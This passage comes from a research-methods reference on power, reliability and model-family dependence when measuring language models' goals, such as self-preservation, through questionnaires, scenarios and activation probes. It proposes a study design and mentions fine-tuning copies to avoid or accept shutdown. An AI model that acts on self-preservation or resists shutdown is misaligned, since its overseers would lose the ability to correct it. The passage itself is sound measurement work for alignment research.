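More reliable measurement can partly make up for having fewer models. Suppose self-report and behaviour would correlate at .50 without random error, and the questionnaire has a reliability of .90. If the behavioural score comes from a single context and has a reliability of .39, the expected correlation is .50 × √(.90 × .39), or .30, and the team needs about 87 models. With ten contexts and a reliability of .83, the expected correlation is .43 and 40 models are enough.

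Detecting a difference between two correlations usually takes more models than detecting a single correlation. In the invented matrix, the two measures of self-preservation correlated at .36, compared with a baseline of .07. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 100 independent models. The questionnaire scores for two different goals correlated at .43, and detecting the difference between .43 and .36 would take about 2,300 models. The team can't realistically test such small differences between single cells, so it should choose comparisons where the rival explanations predict large differences.

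Higher reliability also reduces the number of models needed. If reliability rises from .72 to .90, and goal and method still contribute equally, the correlation for the same goal becomes .45 and the baseline becomes .09. About 54 independent models are then enough to distinguish the two correlations.

### Factor models and simulation

The sample size a factor analysis needs depends on the model. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues in 2013, common models required 30 to 460 subjects. *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures* reports that a model with one factor and loadings of .50 required 190 subjects with three or four indicators, but only 90 with six or eight. Bifactor models need more subjects, and 500 have often, but not always, been enough in simulations.

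Adding indicators helps only up to a point. *Structural Equation Modeling With Many Variables* describes simulations in which the chi-square test rejected a correct model every time with 90 variables and 200 subjects. With 120 variables and 1,000 subjects, it still rejected correct models about 85% of the time. A team with hundreds of questionnaire items should therefore combine them into a few scores before fitting a factor model.

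A team can find the sample size for its own design by simulation:

1. Choose the loadings, factor correlations and error variances that it expects, using a pilot or earlier studies.
2. Generate at least 1,000 artificial data sets of the planned size from those values.
3. Fit the planned factor model to each data set.
4. Record how often the program finds a proper solution, how far the average estimates are from the chosen values, and how often the expected effect is significant.
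5. Change the number of models or indicators until the results are good enough, then repeat with new random numbers.

*OpenWMB*, a set of memory tests, used the R package simsem for this purpose. *Structural equation modeling of psychosocial determinants of health* applied typical standards: average estimates within 10% of the true values, 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value in 91% to 98% of data sets, and power of 80%.

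The simulation should cover several plausible levels of agreement between methods, since nobody knows the true level in advance. *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* simulated both high and low convergent validity and varied the numbers of constructs, methods and occasions.

A study of model goals should also simulate a set of data under each rival explanation. Suppose the analysis finds method effects in 80% of the data sets that contain them, but also in 40% of those in which the methods measure separate constructs. A positive result would then be only twice as likely if there were method effects as if the methods measured separate constructs. Ordinary power analysis would not reveal this, because it covers only data in which the expected effect exists.

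### Models from the same family

The calculations so far treat every model as an independent subject, but models from one developer often share training data, methods and even an original network. Suppose a team tests whether two measures are correlated in 60 models, made up of 12 families of five. The two measures are in fact unrelated, but within a family, models' scores correlate at .6 on each measure. The design effect for the correlation uses the product of the two within-family correlations:

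effective number of models = 60 ÷ (1 + 4 × .6 × .6) = 24.6

When two measures are uncorrelated, a test that treats the 60 models as independent will still find a "significant" correlation about 21% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Adding more models from the same 12 families hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 12 ÷ .36, or about 33, independent models. For estimating an average score, the 60 models are equivalent to only 60 ÷ (1 + 4 × .6), or about 18, independent models.

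The within-family correlation for measures of goals is unknown. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a model's series accounted for about 16% to 22% of the variance in their self-report scores. If series accounted for 20% of the variance in both measures, the 60 models would provide about as much information as 52 independent models. But their sample mixed base and post-trained models, which can differ greatly within a series, so the share may be higher among post-trained models alone.

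Research on shared mistakes suggests that models from different developers are also similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer added 7 or 8 percentage points to this rate, as did sharing a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed.

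In a second data set, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. A team that sorts models by company would have counted these two as independent.

These agreement rates concern individual answers, so researchers can't put them into the formula for the effective number of models, but they show that company names are a poor guide to independence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose comparing models' outputs directly. For 38 models, they measured how well pairs of responses compressed together, after allowing for length and character frequency. Models with less similar text shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families, but the average partial correlation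 was only −.22. A team could use such a measure to avoid near-duplicate models, although nobody has shown that it predicts similarity in goals.

Family structure can distort the factors as well as the error margins. In simulations, Strauss and Preacher found that ignoring groups typically inflates the loadings on the general factor (*Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*).

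To allow for families, researchers can resample whole families instead of single models when they calculate confidence intervals. They can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one family at a time. If the unit of interest is a pair of models, they should resample models rather than pairs, because each model appears in many pairs. In Tieman and Markou's study, for example, each of the 38 models belonged to 37 of the 703 pairs.

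Resampling families can still understate the uncertainty when there are few families. Plisiecki and colleagues had only 11 organisations, so they added a test that treated each organisation as one observation. Warm self-claims rose on average in each of the 11, which would happen about once in 2,000 times if rises and falls were equally likely.

### Which population a larger sample represents

A team that can't find enough separate models can create or collect more variants, but each kind of variant represents a different population.

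| Subjects | Population they represent | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one training run | Stages of that training | Neighbouring stages are very similar |
| Fine-tuned copies of one model | Changes that fine-tuning can make to it | The researchers choose how the copies differ |
| One model playing different characters | Characters that the model can imitate | The differences may say little about the model itself |
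| Public open-weight models | Models that people have released | Many descend from a few base models |
| Current assistants from different developers | Models that people use | There are few of them, and many are closed |

Checkpoints help show when a disposition appears. In one model family with public checkpoints, Plisiecki and colleagues found that unsafe self-claims changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and less in later stages. But even 200 checkpoints from that family would not show how models from different companies differ.

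Researchers can control how much fine-tuned copies of a model vary, including by training goals into them. If they train half the copies to avoid shutdown and half to accept it, even a crude measure will separate the two groups, and correlations between measures will be much higher than among ordinary models. Prompted characters can inflate correlations in the same way, since a prompt can produce differences far larger than those between real assistants.

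Large open collections of models can contain many near-copies, as Hardy and colleagues warn about the leaderboard they analysed. Excluding models can also bias the sample. Plisiecki and colleagues could not score 23 models, mostly post-trained ones that refused many items, and a tendency to refuse may be related to the dispositions under study.

Activation readouts restrict the choice of models further because they require access to the model's weights. Outside researchers can calculate them for open-weight models, but for a closed model only the developer and people it gives access can do so. Probe scores from different networks also have no common scale. A team can create one by running the same reference texts through every model and setting the average score to 0 for texts without the goal and 1 for texts with it.

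Some evidence suggests that results from open models apply more widely. Plisiecki and colleagues had found two factors in 41 assistants available through online services, and both reappeared in their open-weight sample. The loading patterns had similarities of .83 and .93, where 1 means the patterns are proportional. But in their earlier data, open-weight models scored lower on warm self-claims (a correlation of −.33), so average levels may not carry over even if the structure does. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the most capable models may be more alike than those in a broad open collection, which would make correlations across the most capable models smaller.

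A team can check part of this gap by giving the questionnaire and the scenarios to both open and closed models. If the correlation between those two methods differs between open and closed models, the team has no good reason to assume that readouts from open models apply to closed ones. If the correlation is similar, that assumption is more plausible, but the team still hasn't tested it for the readouts.

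### A complete design for the running example

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and no published study appears to have used it. It is meant to show why questionnaires, scenarios and readouts disagree about self-preservation, approval seeking and task completion. The reliabilities below are calculated from the invented variances at the start of this section, so the team should replace those variances with pilot estimates.

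| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Goals | Self-preservation, approval seeking and task completion, plus a preference for short answers as a comparison |
| Methods | Questionnaire, behavioural scenarios and activation readouts |
| Questionnaire indicators | Rated statements, half of them reverse-keyed; choices between equally desirable statements |
| Scenario indicators | Episodes in which the agent pursues the goal by acting; episodes in which it does so by failing to act |
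| Readout indicators | Two probes, trained on texts with different topics and wording |
| Contexts | 24, drawn from the defined range and identical for all methods |
| Repeats | Two per context, each in a new conversation |
| Open-weight models | 120 post-trained assistants, three from each of 40 families |
| Closed models | 20, with questionnaires and scenarios only |

Every method uses the same contexts, so the team can't mistake a difference between contexts for a difference between methods. The team runs the questionnaire, the scenario and the readout on separate copies of the model, so no measure can influence another.

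With 24 contexts and two repeats, each indicator has a reliability of .90. Measuring the goals takes 288 scenario episodes per model (3 goals × 2 kinds of episode × 24 contexts × 2 repeats), or 40,320 for all 140 models.

If scores within a family correlate at .6, the 120 open-weight models are worth about 70 independent ones. That is enough to detect a correlation of .33 with 80% power, and to distinguish .45 from a baseline of .09. If the within-family correlation is only .2, they are worth about 111. Finding 40 unrelated families may be the hardest part, since Plisiecki and colleagues' 206 models came from only 11 organisations. If the team finds fewer families, it should expect less statistical power rather than add more variants to make up the number.

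Before collecting the main data, the team publishes its list of contexts, its definition of a family, its scoring rules and its rules for excluding models. It also commits to four comparisons:

1. Whether different methods agree almost perfectly about the same goal after correction for random error.
2. Whether different goals correlate more strongly within a method than across methods, and whether the extra correlation extends to the preference for short answers.
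3. Whether two methods agree better when both scores come from the same context than when they come from different contexts.
4. Whether the part of the questionnaire score that the scenarios don't predict can predict new behaviour. For example, people could rate reports in which agents describe their own planned replacement.

The third comparison can separate a goal that varies with context from a stable one. Suppose there are no method effects, and the questionnaire and the scenarios both measure the same goal as it changes with context. A score from one context with two repeats has a variance of .2 + .3 + .25 = .75. Across models, a questionnaire score and a scenario score from the same context share the model part and the model-by-context part, so they correlate at .50 ÷ .75 = .67. Scores from different contexts share only the model part, so they correlate at .20 ÷ .75 = .27. If context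 instead affects the two methods' scores in unrelated ways, both correlations are .27.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Random error only | The corrected correlations between methods for the same goal have confidence intervals entirely above .80 |
| Method effects | Correlations between goals are at least .20 higher within a method than across methods, the preference for short answers shows the same excess, and the unexplained part of the questionnaire score doesn't predict new behaviour |
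| Separate constructs under one name | Methods disagree even in the same context, and the unexplained part differs between goals, appears in both questionnaire formats and predicts new behaviour |
| One goal whose level changes with context | Methods agree at least .20 better in the same context than in different contexts |

More than one of these results can occur together, because a method may distort the score for a goal that also varies with context. The cut-offs of .80 and .20 are judgements, and the team should adjust them if its simulations show that they often favour the wrong explanation. If a confidence interval contains a cut-off, the team reports that comparison as undecided.

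The factor model with nine factors comes second, because 72 parameters are a lot for data equivalent to about 70 independent models. The team fits it only if simulations that include the family structure recover the correct values. Models with planted goals provide a separate check that each measure can detect the goal. A team responsible for one agent should also analyse that agent across many more contexts.
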